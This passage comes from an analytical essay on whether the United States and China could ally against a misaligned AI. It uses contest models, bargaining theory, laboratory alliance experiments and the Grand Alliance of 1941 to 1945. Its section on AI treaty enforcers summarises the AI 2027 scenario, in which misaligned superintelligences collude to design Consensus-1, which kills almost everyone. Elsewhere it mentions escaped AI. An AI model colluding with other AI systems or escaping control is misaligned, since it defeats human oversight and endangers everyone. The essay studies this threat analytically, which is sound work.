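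A halt to AI development resembles this second kind of defence. If either China or the United States stopped all large training runs while the other continued, the side that stopped could not compensate by stopping more thoroughly. A doubting partner would therefore do much more harm to a halt than to a campaign against an AI that had already escaped, where one country's security teams could do some of another's work.

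Belief in the danger still does not override rivalry if the allies fear each other as much as they fear C. Suppose the loser of the final fight suffers a loss of 4,500, the same as from defeat by C. Beating C then leaves each ally facing another fight it could lose just as badly, so the alliance's chance falls from 91 percent with peaceful sharing to 73 percent.

Relations between the United States and China in late 2026 suggest that fear of AI does not yet outweigh fear of the other country. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development for safety reasons and wrote that this would require cooperation with China. The same essay said that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by continuing to restrict its purchases of advanced chips, which makes the warning hard for China to accept. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising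 "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington later that month. Xi said that AI should develop "always under human control", while Trump argued for unrestricted development to preserve the American lead, according to The Business Times in *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

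When Trump and Xi met again in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

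These agreements meet Greminger's low bar. An incident channel could be valuable in an emergency, but it requires almost no sacrifice, and neither government has given up computing power or a technical lead in response to the common danger. However, their behaviour before an attack is only weak evidence of what they would do during one. Churchill changed his attitude towards Moscow on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, when Britain had already been at war with Germany for almost two years. Governments might set aside their rivalry as quickly if a misaligned AI attacked them openly, but the halt that MIRI wants would have to begin before such an attack.

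## The view that the order after victory should be settled first

The third view is that allies can remove much of their expected rivalry before it does harm by agreeing in advance how to share what they win. In the basic contest model, a believable promise of an even split raised the alliance's chance of winning from one in five to one in three. It is hard to explain why rivals would want such an agreement and why they would keep it once the enemy is gone.

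### Two powers and a gamble

Forethought, a research organisation, addresses the first question in its March 2026 paper on post-AGI agreements. The paper concerns two rival powers with no common enemy. Its example is the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. Each power controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both powers think they are equally likely to win.

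The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average. But Forethought assumes that the powers have logarithmic utility, meaning that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 1 unit counts as zero, 10 as one, 100 as two and 10,000 as four. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth two, the same as a certain 100 units, so each power would prefer an even split, which would give it 5,000.

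In this example, the gain comes entirely from dislike of risk. A power that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at 5,000.5 units and very slightly prefer it to the split. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might strongly prefer the gamble. In the contest model, peaceful sharing helped instead by sparing the allies the losses of fighting each other. Real rivals could have both reasons to settle.

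The terms they would accept depend on the odds. If the United States has a probability p of winning, it values the gamble at 4p on the logarithmic scale, the same as a certain 10^(4p) units. An even split is worth about 3.7, the logarithm of 5,000, so the United States accepts one only if 4p is below 3.7, which means p is below about 0.92. By the same reasoning, China accepts one only if p is above about 0.08. Outside that range, the favourite would rather gamble than take half, but both would still prefer some uneven split to gambling.

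| Stronger power's chance of dominance | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Units left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain from a settlement shrinks as the winner becomes clear, because the favourite's demands rise much faster than the other side's demands fall. Once the outcome is certain, the favourite wants everything, so the two sides have nothing left to trade.

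Forethought argues that both powers should expect the surplus from an agreement to shrink with time, whatever the odds are now. If the stronger power's chance is 90 percent and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 85 or 95, the expected surplus falls from 6,016 units to about 5,586, because a move towards certainty reduces the surplus more than an equal move away from it raises it. The weaker power is more eager to sign now. The stronger one has some reason to wait, but its rival can compensate it with a larger share of today's surplus.

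All this assumes that the two governments agree about the odds, but each might privately think itself the likely winner. If each put its own chance at 80 percent, each would demand only about 1,585 units and a deal would still be easy. If each put its own chance at 95 percent, their demands would add up to more than the 10,000 units available.

### What a settlement would do for an alliance

In an alliance against a misaligned AI, both powers could lose to the AI, an outcome that Forethought's example leaves out. Combining the example with the contest model gives a rough idea of how a settlement would affect their joint effort. Suppose that defeat by the AI leaves each ally with 1 unit, that the AI has four at stake on the logarithmic scale, as much as a power that could win everything, and that what each side gives up through effort is measured on the same scale. Without a settlement, victory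 leads to the gamble and is worth two to each ally, so the alliance wins with probability 2/(2 + 4), or 33 percent. With a trusted even split, victory is worth 3.7 to each ally, and the alliance's probability of winning rises to 48 percent.

The allies may consider defeat by the AI far worse than defeat by each other. If they rate defeat by the AI as equivalent to being left with a ten-thousandth of a unit, a settlement raises what each has at stake from 6 to 7.7 and their chance of winning from 60 to 66 percent. A settlement helps most when the allies fear each other about as much as they fear the AI, but that is also when they will find it hardest to trust a settlement.

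Forethought's argument about timing applies well to a war against an AI. At the start, neither ally knows whose data centres will survive or whose engineers will find the decisive method. Near the end they can see who is ahead, as the Allies could by the time they met at Yalta. The weaker ally also has bargaining power until the AI is defeated, because its partner still needs its help.

The drawback of guaranteeing each ally half is that neither can earn a larger share by doing more against the AI. A settlement could instead guarantee each ally enough to live safely and divide the rest according to what each contributed.

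### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A settlement can share out both benefits and power. Benefit-sharing distributes what advanced AI produces without much changing who is stronger. For example, a leading country might offer money, new medicines, or monitored use of its best models. Power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver, for example by giving it offensive military technology, a veto over how the most capable systems are developed, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow whoever holds them to run it). The two overlap, since a large income that nobody can revoke will also buy power.

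Benefits might persuade a country with no serious AI programme to adopt safety rules, but they are less likely to persuade China to give up a programme that rivals the American one. If China stopped in exchange for remote access to American models, Washington could cut off that access at any time, and China would by then have lost much of its means to respond. A share of power is a more convincing offer because the recipient can use it to defend the rest of the bargain.

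For the same reason, power is harder to give away. A government that has handed over model weights cannot take them back, and the weights can then be stolen from one more place. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology, may have helped nuclear weapons spread. Any payment for restraint can also backfire if it encourages a country to build up its AI programme to have more to sell.

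Sharing the benefits of victory gives every member of an alliance against an AI more reason to fight, but it does little to reduce the fear that one partner will use victory to dominate the others. A government with that fear would want to know who will control the surviving AI systems, chip factories and data centres.

### How earlier victors bound themselves

Strong states have sometimes limited their own power after winning a war. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, describes victory as a windfall of power that the leading state can use to dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. To build such an order, it must calm their fears that it will dominate or abandon them.

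Britain after 1815, and the United States after 1919 and 1945, proposed increasingly extensive institutions for this purpose. Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power", so that a state with a temporary lead cannot use it to gain a permanent one. Domestic constitutions limit parties that win elections in the same way, and the losers can accept defeat because they have not lost everything. The leading state accepts restraint in return for other states' commitment to an order that suits it.

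Ikenberry's main case is the United States, which from 1944 to 1951 led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry thinks the restraint these commitments imposed still mattered four decades later, when Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because they thought Western states bound together in this way were less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

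Most of these institutions were created after the winner was known, when on Forethought's account there should have been little left to trade. Ikenberry even argues that a wide gap in power helps, because the leader has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear without a deal. Both accounts can hold, depending on what the leader wants. The United States in 1945 wanted other countries' willing cooperation and was ready to give up short-term gains for an order that would last. A power with a decisive strategic advantage might need nobody's cooperation and never expect to lose its lead, in which case it would have far less reason to accept limits on its power.

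Ikenberry also finds that binding institutions work better among democracies, which is discouraging for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state. The Iraq War strengthened such doubts, since the United States invaded in 2003 without explicit authorisation from the Security Council it had helped to create. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, re-examined the book's arguments in light of that war and the rise of China.

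### The temptation to break the deal

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, replied that history is full of powerful parties that broke their earlier promises. This commitment problem is the main objection to an advance settlement. In an article on the causes of war, Fearon (1995) pointed out that it can undermine even a bargain that both sides prefer. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep its word.

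Forethought's figures give a rough idea of how large a lead would make a breach attractive. Suppose each power holds 5,000 units under the deal, and one could try to seize everything, ending up with 10,000 if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. By the earlier arithmetic, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92 percent. A moderate lead would therefore not destroy an even settlement. A lopsided settlement is more fragile, because a power that had accepted 1,000 units would gain from an attempt with any chance of success above 75 percent.

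But a power with a decisive strategic advantage would be nearly certain to succeed, so the settlement would fail when the weaker power most needed it. The weaker power can foresee this. According to Tingley, who studies bargaining over time, the more a power in that position cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now.

A settlement has value even if it may not last. Suppose both powers think their deal has an even chance of lasting, and that if it fails they return to the original gamble. The deal is then worth as much to each as receiving 707 units for sure, compared with 100 for the gamble alone. But if one power lowers its guard and would lose everything if the other cheated, it should sign only if it thinks the other is more than 54 percent likely to keep its word.

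The effect on a joint war effort is similar. In the contest model with a prize of 450, allies who thought a promised even split had a 50 percent chance of being honoured would win 27 percent of the time. This gives them a little over half of the improvement they would get from a promise they were certain would be honoured. Experiments can partly settle how far people believe promises that nobody can enforce.

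### Holding out for better terms

Allies also have to agree on the terms, which can be harder when the settlement will last. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models this with two states and two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. They both hold out, which harms them both, until one gives way. They then carry out the chosen deal, and each is tempted to cheat for a quick gain. If either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

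Political scientists call the weight that states give to later gains and losses the "shadow of the future". A long shadow makes a deal easier to enforce, because a state that cheats gives up many years of cooperation. Enforcement is also easier if each side can detect cheating quickly. Between two equally powerful states, even terms hold best, since the side that gets less from an uneven deal has more reason to cheat.

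While the two states are still bargaining, however, a long shadow makes them more stubborn. Better terms would pay off for longer, and a year's delay matters less to a state that values next year almost as much as this one. If the dispute is not resolved at once, the expected delay in the model is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x − y is how much more a state's preferred deal is worth to it each year than the other deal, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly harm to each state from having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, x − y is 1, the harm to each state is 5 and r is 10 percent. The average delay is then one year. If r falls to 1 percent, it rises to ten years.

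These are the longest average delays the model allows, and states settle sooner in some of its equilibria. Fearon also concedes that states can usually offer compromises instead of choosing between two fixed deals. With compromises available, they might settle immediately if each knew exactly how much the other needed an agreement. Delay can return when they don't know, because a state can hold out to show that it can manage without a deal.

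An agreement on how to divide the long-run future would bind the parties for longer than almost any treaty in history, so Fearon's model gives a reason to expect very hard bargaining over it. An AI attack would push allies to settle sooner by making delay more harmful. If each ally's yearly loss from having no deal rose from 5 to 50, the average delay in Fearon's example would fall from one year to about five weeks. Allies would therefore settle most readily under attack. Forethought advises settling much earlier, when the outcome is still uncertain, but governments would then feel little pressure to concede anything.

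Fearon's historical cases fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the decisive concessions came only in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The early Cold War arms race lasted much longer. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that American bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out and let the Soviets give way first. An American government that leads in AI and advanced chips could reason the same way about China.

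In negotiations among many countries, a state may be less willing to hold out if it fears that the others will sign without it. This works only if the others don't need that state. An agreement on advanced AI would be worth little without both the United States and China, so neither has much reason to fear being left out.

### Balanced growth with retaliation

Forethought's first remedy is for the two powers to grow in step and answer small violations with small punishments. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought compares this to the American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arsenals. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation.

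Those treaties became possible only when the two sides could check on each other, because states seldom bargain seriously over promises they expect to be unenforceable. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it expected them to spy. According to Fearon, serious bargaining began with matters that each side could monitor from a distance. The test ban of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which were easy to detect, and satellites made it possible to verify the arms limits of 1972.

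Several proposals for AI therefore concentrate on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the computation used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for a possible later agreement.

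The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a fuller version of balanced growth. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up their systems slowly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would also spread the technology's power widely and keep the arrangement reversible. If it worked, no country would come close to the lead that makes a breach worthwhile.

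Large data centres are easier to find than an improved algorithm, and Forethought itself warns that a power might assemble the decisive technology in secret. Retaliation would then come too late. Fearon points out that the threat of retaliation cannot protect a deal if a violation leaves the victim too weak to punish it. He sees the same danger in agreements to end civil wars, where a faction that seizes the government can cripple its opponents with a single breach.

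The settlement would also weaken the joint effort it was supposed to strengthen if each wartime ally held back computing power and engineers so that it could punish a breach after the war.

### AI systems that enforce a treaty

An enforcer that the parties could not overrule would avoid some of these difficulties. Forethought suggests that each power could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against a breach, even if its own leaders would by then prefer not to. It compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could respond in a more measured way. A power that broke the treaty could also have its own assets damaged by a system it had installed for that purpose. Each power would let the other inspect these arrangements.

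Alternatively, the powers could jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems. Nobody has managed to create such a world police force, partly because states would have a strong reason to try to capture any force strong enough to restrain great powers. Forethought hopes that an AI designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to check. It admits that one power might struggle to verify what the other's system would do, and that leaders might reject such mechanisms as too strange and untested.

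The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates both the attraction and the danger of settling the order first. In one of its endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence propose a common successor called Consensus-1, supposedly programmed to want both countries to flourish. Each country replaces its existing AI with Consensus-1 in stages and under inspection, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. If a country broke the agreement after converting 30 percent of its machines, it would have to fight those machines as well as its rival.

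But both superintelligences are misaligned, and the successor they design serves a compromise between their goals and eventually kills almost everyone. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, includes a version in which Consensus-1 acts as a property court. It limits one AI to a quarter of the resources of space and another to half, and sends robotic police after violators.

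To build a trustworthy AI enforcer, an alliance would already need to have solved much of the problem that produced the misaligned AI it was fighting. If it had not, its members would have to place themselves under an AI that might also be misaligned, just after defeating the first. Timing is also a problem, because the prospect of enforcement can encourage allies to fight harder only if they believe in it during the war. The stronger ally could break a promise to build the enforcer after victory, just as it could break its other promises.

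### Limited and expiring deals

A less ambitious settlement would cover only certain resources or a limited period. Forethought gives the example of a deal on resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would become.

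Fearon's model suggests that short-term deals are quicker to reach, because each side gains less by holding out. Governments often agree quickly to support a currency together, but they can argue for decades over borders, which both sides expect to be permanent. A short-term deal also limits the damage if leaders sign something they later regret. Forethought takes that risk seriously, because leaders would be making very consequential choices before they understood much about the world they were dividing.

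If one power is much stronger as the deal nears its end, it can dictate the new terms, and the other loses most of the insurance that an early agreement was meant to provide. In Forethought's example, a power with a 1 percent chance of dominance would accept little more than 1 unit out of 10,000. Both sides can foresee this, so they may start racing for a better position well before the deal expires, and the deal may collapse early.

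If the powers merged some of their capabilities, they would be less able to separate when a deal ends. Forethought points to the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. It also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. Allies at war with an AI might have to merge some capabilities anyway, such as by building common tools to find its hidden copies. If every ally could keep and operate these tools on its own after the victory, the tools would give none of them a lead, and no ally would have to rely on another's promise to use them.

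To fight the war together, the allies might need to settle only a few matters, such as who will hold any captured AI systems and in what order the data centres will restart. Such an agreement would leave the long-run future open, but it would reduce the fear that a partner will seize the enemy's technology or switch its own machines back on first. Inspectors could check a restart schedule by measuring electricity use at known sites, which is easier than checking a promise never to seek dominance.

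## What laboratory experiments found

In the basic contest model, allies who expect to fight each other after victory put in about a third as much joint effort as allies who will share the prize peacefully. Economists have tested this by paying students to play such games. An experimenter can change one rule and keep everything else the same. Evidence from wars is harder to interpret because governments choose their allies and make their settlements with the war in mind.

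### An experiment whose result reversed

Ke and colleagues ran the first version of their *Brothers in arms* experiment at the University of Munich in 2010, with 240 students. Most of them played the three-player contest for 12 rounds. Each kept the same role, as an ally or as the lone enemy C, but the computer regrouped the players every round. Each player could spend up to 250 tokens competing for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. A wheel of fortune, divided in proportion to the two sides' spending, picked the winner. In some sessions, victorious allies received half the prize each. In others, they had to spend again on a second wheel, which awarded the whole prize to one of them.

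In a working paper that year, Ke and colleagues reported no significant drop in effort among allies who expected the second fight. In the last six rounds, each ally spent about 74 tokens when the allies would share the prize and about 67 when they would fight over it. The model predicts averages of 25 and 9. C spent about 137 tokens in the first case and 165 in the second, so the alliance had a nearly even chance of winning in both cases.

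This is weaker evidence against the hold-up problem than it looks. Based on the paper's standard error, the true effect of an expected fight could plausibly have been anything from a drop of 26 tokens per ally to a rise of 13. The model predicts a drop of 16 tokens, which is well inside that range. In proportional terms, though, the model predicts a drop of almost two-thirds, or about 47 tokens, and the data do contradict that.

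Ke and colleagues suggested that players may enjoy winning for its own sake. This enjoyment would act like the added harm of defeat in the previous calculations, because a later fight over the prize would not take it away. Or an ally might spend heavily against C to show its partner how badly it wants to win, hoping to discourage the partner in the second fight. Some students may also have enjoyed the wheel and wanted another turn.

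The students' own accounts fit the theory better than their spending did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 48 percent of the allies who expected a fight admitted trying to spend less than their partner to benefit from the partner's effort, compared with about 32 percent of those who would share peacefully.

Having been allies did little to reduce spending in the final contest. In the later rounds, former allies spent about 172 tokens each, while pairs of strangers playing the same contest spent about 180. Both figures are far above the model's prediction of 112.5. Among former allies, 37.5 percent said they had tried to keep spending low for their mutual benefit, compared with 17 percent of strangers, but this made no significant difference to what they spent.

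Both main conclusions had changed by 2012. In the abstract of a conference version that year, Ke and colleagues reported that the expected fight does reduce the allies' joint effort, and that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do. They kept these conclusions in their 2013 article.

The article published in 2013 probably rests on different data from the 2010 text. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) reports that two allies together spent only half as much as their enemy, even when they knew they would share the prize peacefully. The model predicts this, but in the 2010 data the two sides spent about the same. This evidence is not conclusive, because *each* ally in the 2010 data spent about half as much as the enemy, and whoever wrote the summary may have confused one ally's spending with the pair's total.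 The Queensland University of Technology's repository offers the 2010 text under a cover page for the 2013 article, so readers can easily mistake the earlier finding for the final one.

The published conclusion deserves more weight than the working paper's, partly because the same economists found a similar effect in a second experiment.

### Allies who can choose peace

In the first experiment, the rules determined whether the victors shared the prize or fought over it. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let the victors decide in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*. The researchers recruited 282 students to play 24 rounds and kept the prize at 450 tokens. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or to fight for all of it, and a single vote to fight was enough to start a fight nine times out of ten.

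When the allies could split the winnings evenly, 24 percent of winning alliances fought. Allies who cared only about money should have voted for the split, which was worth 225 tokens to each of them. In the model, fighting was worth 112.5. When the peaceful split was 70/30, with the larger share going to one of the allies at random after the victory, 54.5 percent of winning alliances fought.

Most of the increase came from players who had drawn the small share. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than players offered an even split, although their 30 percent of the prize, or 135 tokens, was still more than the fight was worth. In practice the fight was worth even less, because former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with about 60. A player who rejected the small share therefore gave up about 75 tokens to deprive a partner of about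 255. Ke and colleagues interpret this as a concern with relative position, in which people may prefer an equal chance in a costly fight to a peace that leaves them with less than their partner.

Allies seem to have anticipated their later conflict with each other. In the second half of the experiment, each spent about 54 tokens against C when the split would be even and about 17 fewer when it would be 70/30, a drop of 32 percent. The contest model predicts a drop of about 37 percent if allies correctly foresee how often they will fight each other and how little that will leave them. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the margin of error for the drop runs from 2 tokens to more than 30. Risk aversion may also explain some of the drop. With a 70/30 split, allies did not know while fighting C which share they would be offered, and a cautious player would value that gamble less than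 a certain half even without expecting a fight with the other ally.

Allies were also more likely to fight each other if they had contributed unequally against C. An ally who had spent 50 tokens more than its partner was about five percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than one who had spent the same amount. Once a fight began, a gap of that size raised each player's spending by about 17 tokens. The bigger contributor may have felt entitled to more, wanted to punish a free-rider or hoped to recover what it had spent. An advance settlement that guarantees equal shares could therefore break down because one ally contributed more than the other.

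The version of the study that Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) published two years later has the same main conclusions.

### When help strengthens a future rival

In both Munich experiments, what an ally spent against C could not be used against that ally later. *Partners or rivals* (Chao, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 144 students in Shanghai in which it could. Two pairs competed for a prize, and each player invested between 0 and 20 units in the pair's effort. The winning partners shared the prize equally and then competed against each other for a second one, nine times as large. In that second contest, the experimenters let each partner use none, a tenth or nine-tenths of what the other had invested in the first.

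| Part of an investment the partner could later use | Investment predicted | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16.6 |
| A tenth | 20 | 14.2 |
| Nine-tenths | 0 | 9.7 |

Chao and colleagues conclude that expecting to compete later does little harm by itself, and that cooperation suffers badly only when partners can turn a large part of each other's help against them. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less secure because the partners became rivals in all three versions, leaving no comparison group without later rivalry. The second contest also cost the partners nothing to play, and pure chance decided it when no investment could be reused. The contest model would not predict that such rivalry weakens an alliance, since it uses up none of the prize.

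Players invested almost half of what they could even when nine-tenths of their help could be turned against them, although purely self-interested players would have invested nothing. Chao and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of error and goodwill, and estimate that players gave their partner's payoff a quarter of the weight they gave their own. Investment fell over the ten rounds in this version and rose in the other two, so players moved closer to the predictions with experience.

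*Cooperation and distributive conflict* (Bayer, 2016) reports an experiment with 444 students in South Australia that involved no enemy. Two players with 20 units each could invest in a common project, which multiplied their investment by either 1.6 or 3. They then spent resources on a contest over the proceeds, and each received a share proportional to their spending. If they could spend freely on the contest, players who looked ahead and cared only about their own earnings would have invested nothing and kept their 20 units.

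Participants invested anyway. When the project tripled their money, they ended up with about 30 units each, even after what they spent on the contest. When it multiplied their money by only 1.6, they ended up with 18.8, less than if they had never cooperated. Investment in this less profitable project fell over the rounds, while investment in the other held steady. People may cooperate with a future rival more than theory predicts, and sometimes end up worse off as a result.

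In half of Bayer's sessions, players had to pay for both the project and the contest out of the same 20 units. In theory this can help when the project triples their money, because two players who have both invested heavily have little left to fight with. But the students in these sessions invested less than those who could spend freely on the contest. Bayer's explanation is that they were careful not to leave themselves defenceless. They earned an average of 27.8 units from the better project, compared with 30.3 for those who could spend freely.

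In the Shanghai and South Australia experiments, people held back most when helping would strengthen a future opponent or use up their own defences. This fits the earlier argument that it would be especially hard to get an ally to shut down data centres.

### Promises that nobody enforces

In their second experiment, Ke and colleagues tested promises by having some allies state, before the fight against C, whether they meant to split the prize or fight over it. The statements were not binding. In one version only the experimenters saw them, and in another all the players did.

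| Peaceful split and type of statement | Stated an intention to split | Voted to fight after victory | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, no statement | n/a | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30, no statement | n/a | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Even, secret statement | 80.9% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Even, public statement | 88.9% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Public promises of peace did not make peace more common or raise the allies' effort against C. About one in ten victorious players publicly promised to split the prize and then voted to fight. When statements were secret and could not mislead a partner, about one in 18 made the same switch, so some of the public promises were probably meant to deceive.

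Hostile statements had more effect. Allies whose partner publicly announced a fight spent about 31 fewer tokens against C. The announcement was credible because a player with peaceful intentions gained little by making it.

Players who *secretly* stated that they would fight spent about 40 tokens more against C than those who stated that they would split. So an ally that fears its partner may hold back, while an ally that plans to seize everything may fight harder because it expects more from victory. The second effect could also arise if the most competitive students spent heavily at every stage. It might disappear in a real war, where an ally with such plans would want to save its strength for the later fight. In this experiment, spending against C did not weaken a player in that fight.

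Ke and colleagues reshuffled the players every round, so players had little chance to build a reputation. Chao and colleagues showed how much this matters in a further experiment with 192 students. This time each player decided whether to use a small or large part of the partner's investment in the second contest, and some pairs could tell each other their intentions beforehand.

The option of making such agreements had almost no effect among players who met a new partner every round. Those who could communicate chose restraint 7 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could not. Among players who kept the same partner throughout, the figures were 36 percent with communication and 12 percent without. Communication also raised these players' average investment from 13.0 to 17.4 units, higher than the average in any version of the first experiment. Agreements were valuable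 even though players often broke them. The contest model also suggests that a settlement can be valuable with only an even chance of lasting.

*Communication and Conflict Management* (2015), a study of a repeated conflict, reports an even stronger effect. Most players stopped spending on the conflict after they were able to communicate, and they did not resume when they could no longer do so. Giving a third party the power to punish them did not improve on this. Communication was less effective when the prize could not be divided.

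Promises between the United States and China would resemble those between fixed partners, unless one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage by cheating once. Dominance is also hard for two powers to divide.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these games were small. Students in the first Munich experiment earned an average of 14 euros for about an hour. They did take the money seriously, since doubling the prize to 900 tokens roughly doubled their effort. But when a prize is worth 10 euros, the pleasure of winning can easily matter as much as the money. A government that could lose its data centres or its independence might respond to an expected fight much more as the model predicts.

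Students also decided alone, anonymously and quickly, with 60 seconds for each choice in Shanghai. Governments have intelligence agencies, rival factions and months or years to think, but it is unclear whether this makes them better allies. They can look for signs that a partner is holding back, but they also employ people whose job is to suspect that it is.

The computer chose everyone's allies, which may exaggerate free-riding. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that allies who had chosen to join together coped better with free-riding than allies forced together. Players determined to spend heavily preferred to stand alone. When the experimenters put them in an alliance anyway, they spent even more and their partners spent less. An alliance against a misaligned AI might be closer to the imposed kind, because who had to join would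 depend largely on where the chips and data centres were.

More recent experiments give players more freedom but were designed to study different questions. In *How alliances form and conflict ensues*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2024) let players choose their friends and rivals and attack a victim together, but the rules divide the victim's resources evenly among the attackers, so they cannot dispute how to share them. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) study how economic prospects and shifts in power affect a player's decision to challenge a rival, which is more relevant to what happens after a common enemy has gone.

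The allies in the Munich and Shanghai experiments also began as strangers, whereas the United States and China would begin as rivals. Beekman, Cheung and Levely (2014) found in *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* that conflict increased cooperation within groups and reduced it between groups that had fought each other. Groups with no shared past cooperated more when cooperation became more profitable, but former opponents did not. If governments behave the same way, the prospect of larger gains may not persuade old rivals to cooperate.

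None of these games included an enemy whose victory would be a catastrophe. A student who lost to C gave up some tokens and played the next round. The experiments therefore cannot test whether a grave enough threat overrides rivalry. The best evidence on that comes from allies who faced conquest.

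## What the alliance of 1941 to 1945 shows

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States fought Nazi Germany as the Grand Alliance, though many of their officials expected trouble with one another after the war. These officials left detailed records, so historians can compare what they wrote about the postwar order with what they did during the war. If expecting rivalry weakened the joint effort, there should be cases where an ally held something back for the sake of its position after victory and had no better reason to. A few episodes fit that description, but fewer than the alliance's bitter end might suggest.

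### What the allies expected of each other

The International Churchill Society's *Russian barbarism* quotes Churchill writing in October 1942, with German armies still at Stalingrad, that it would be "a measureless disaster" if "Russian barbarism" overlaid the old states of Europe. A year later the British War Cabinet discussed splitting Germany into several states. According to the minutes in *War Cabinet* (1943), from a collection at the London School of Economics, one objection was that Russia's growing power might make this unwise. Whoever raised that objection was already thinking of Germany as a counterweight to Russia, while Russia was still Britain's ally.

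Some American officers were blunter. In March 1943 General Thomas Handy told George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that victory would mean nothing "unless we also win the peace". Handy wanted the United States to be strong at the peace table, so he favored giving its allies only equipment they could use better and sooner than American troops could. That August an officer on the General Staff recommended pouring forces into western Europe and wrote "Get to Berlin FIRST". Such frankness was rare, according to *British-American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Most army planners left politics to others and wanted to finish the war quickly.

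Other officials made the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. In August 1943 General J. H. Burns, who worked on supplies for the Soviet Union, sent Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins a military estimate that the Soviet Union would dominate Europe once Germany fell. At the time, two German divisions faced the British and Americans in Sicily, while about 200 faced the Red Army. The memo, in Teaching American History's *Executive of the President's Soviet Protocol Committee to the President's Special Assistant* (1943), concludes that the United States should therefore seek Soviet friendship and give the Soviet Union as much help as possible. Archibald Clark Kerr (1943), the British ambassador in Moscow, likewise told Churchill that Britain had to keep Stalin's confidence, even at some sacrifice, because it would need his cooperation for years after the war.

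British officials also thought any rivalry was some way off. In April 1944 the Foreign Office predicted that the Soviet Union would spend at least the first five years after the war rebuilding and would not threaten British strategic interests during that period, according to a memorandum in the LSE collection (1944). *Memorandum by British Foreign Secretary A. Eden to the War Cabinet* (1944) treated Soviet collaboration with the West as one of two broad possibilities. In the basic contest model, by contrast, the later fight is certain and immediate.

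### The second front

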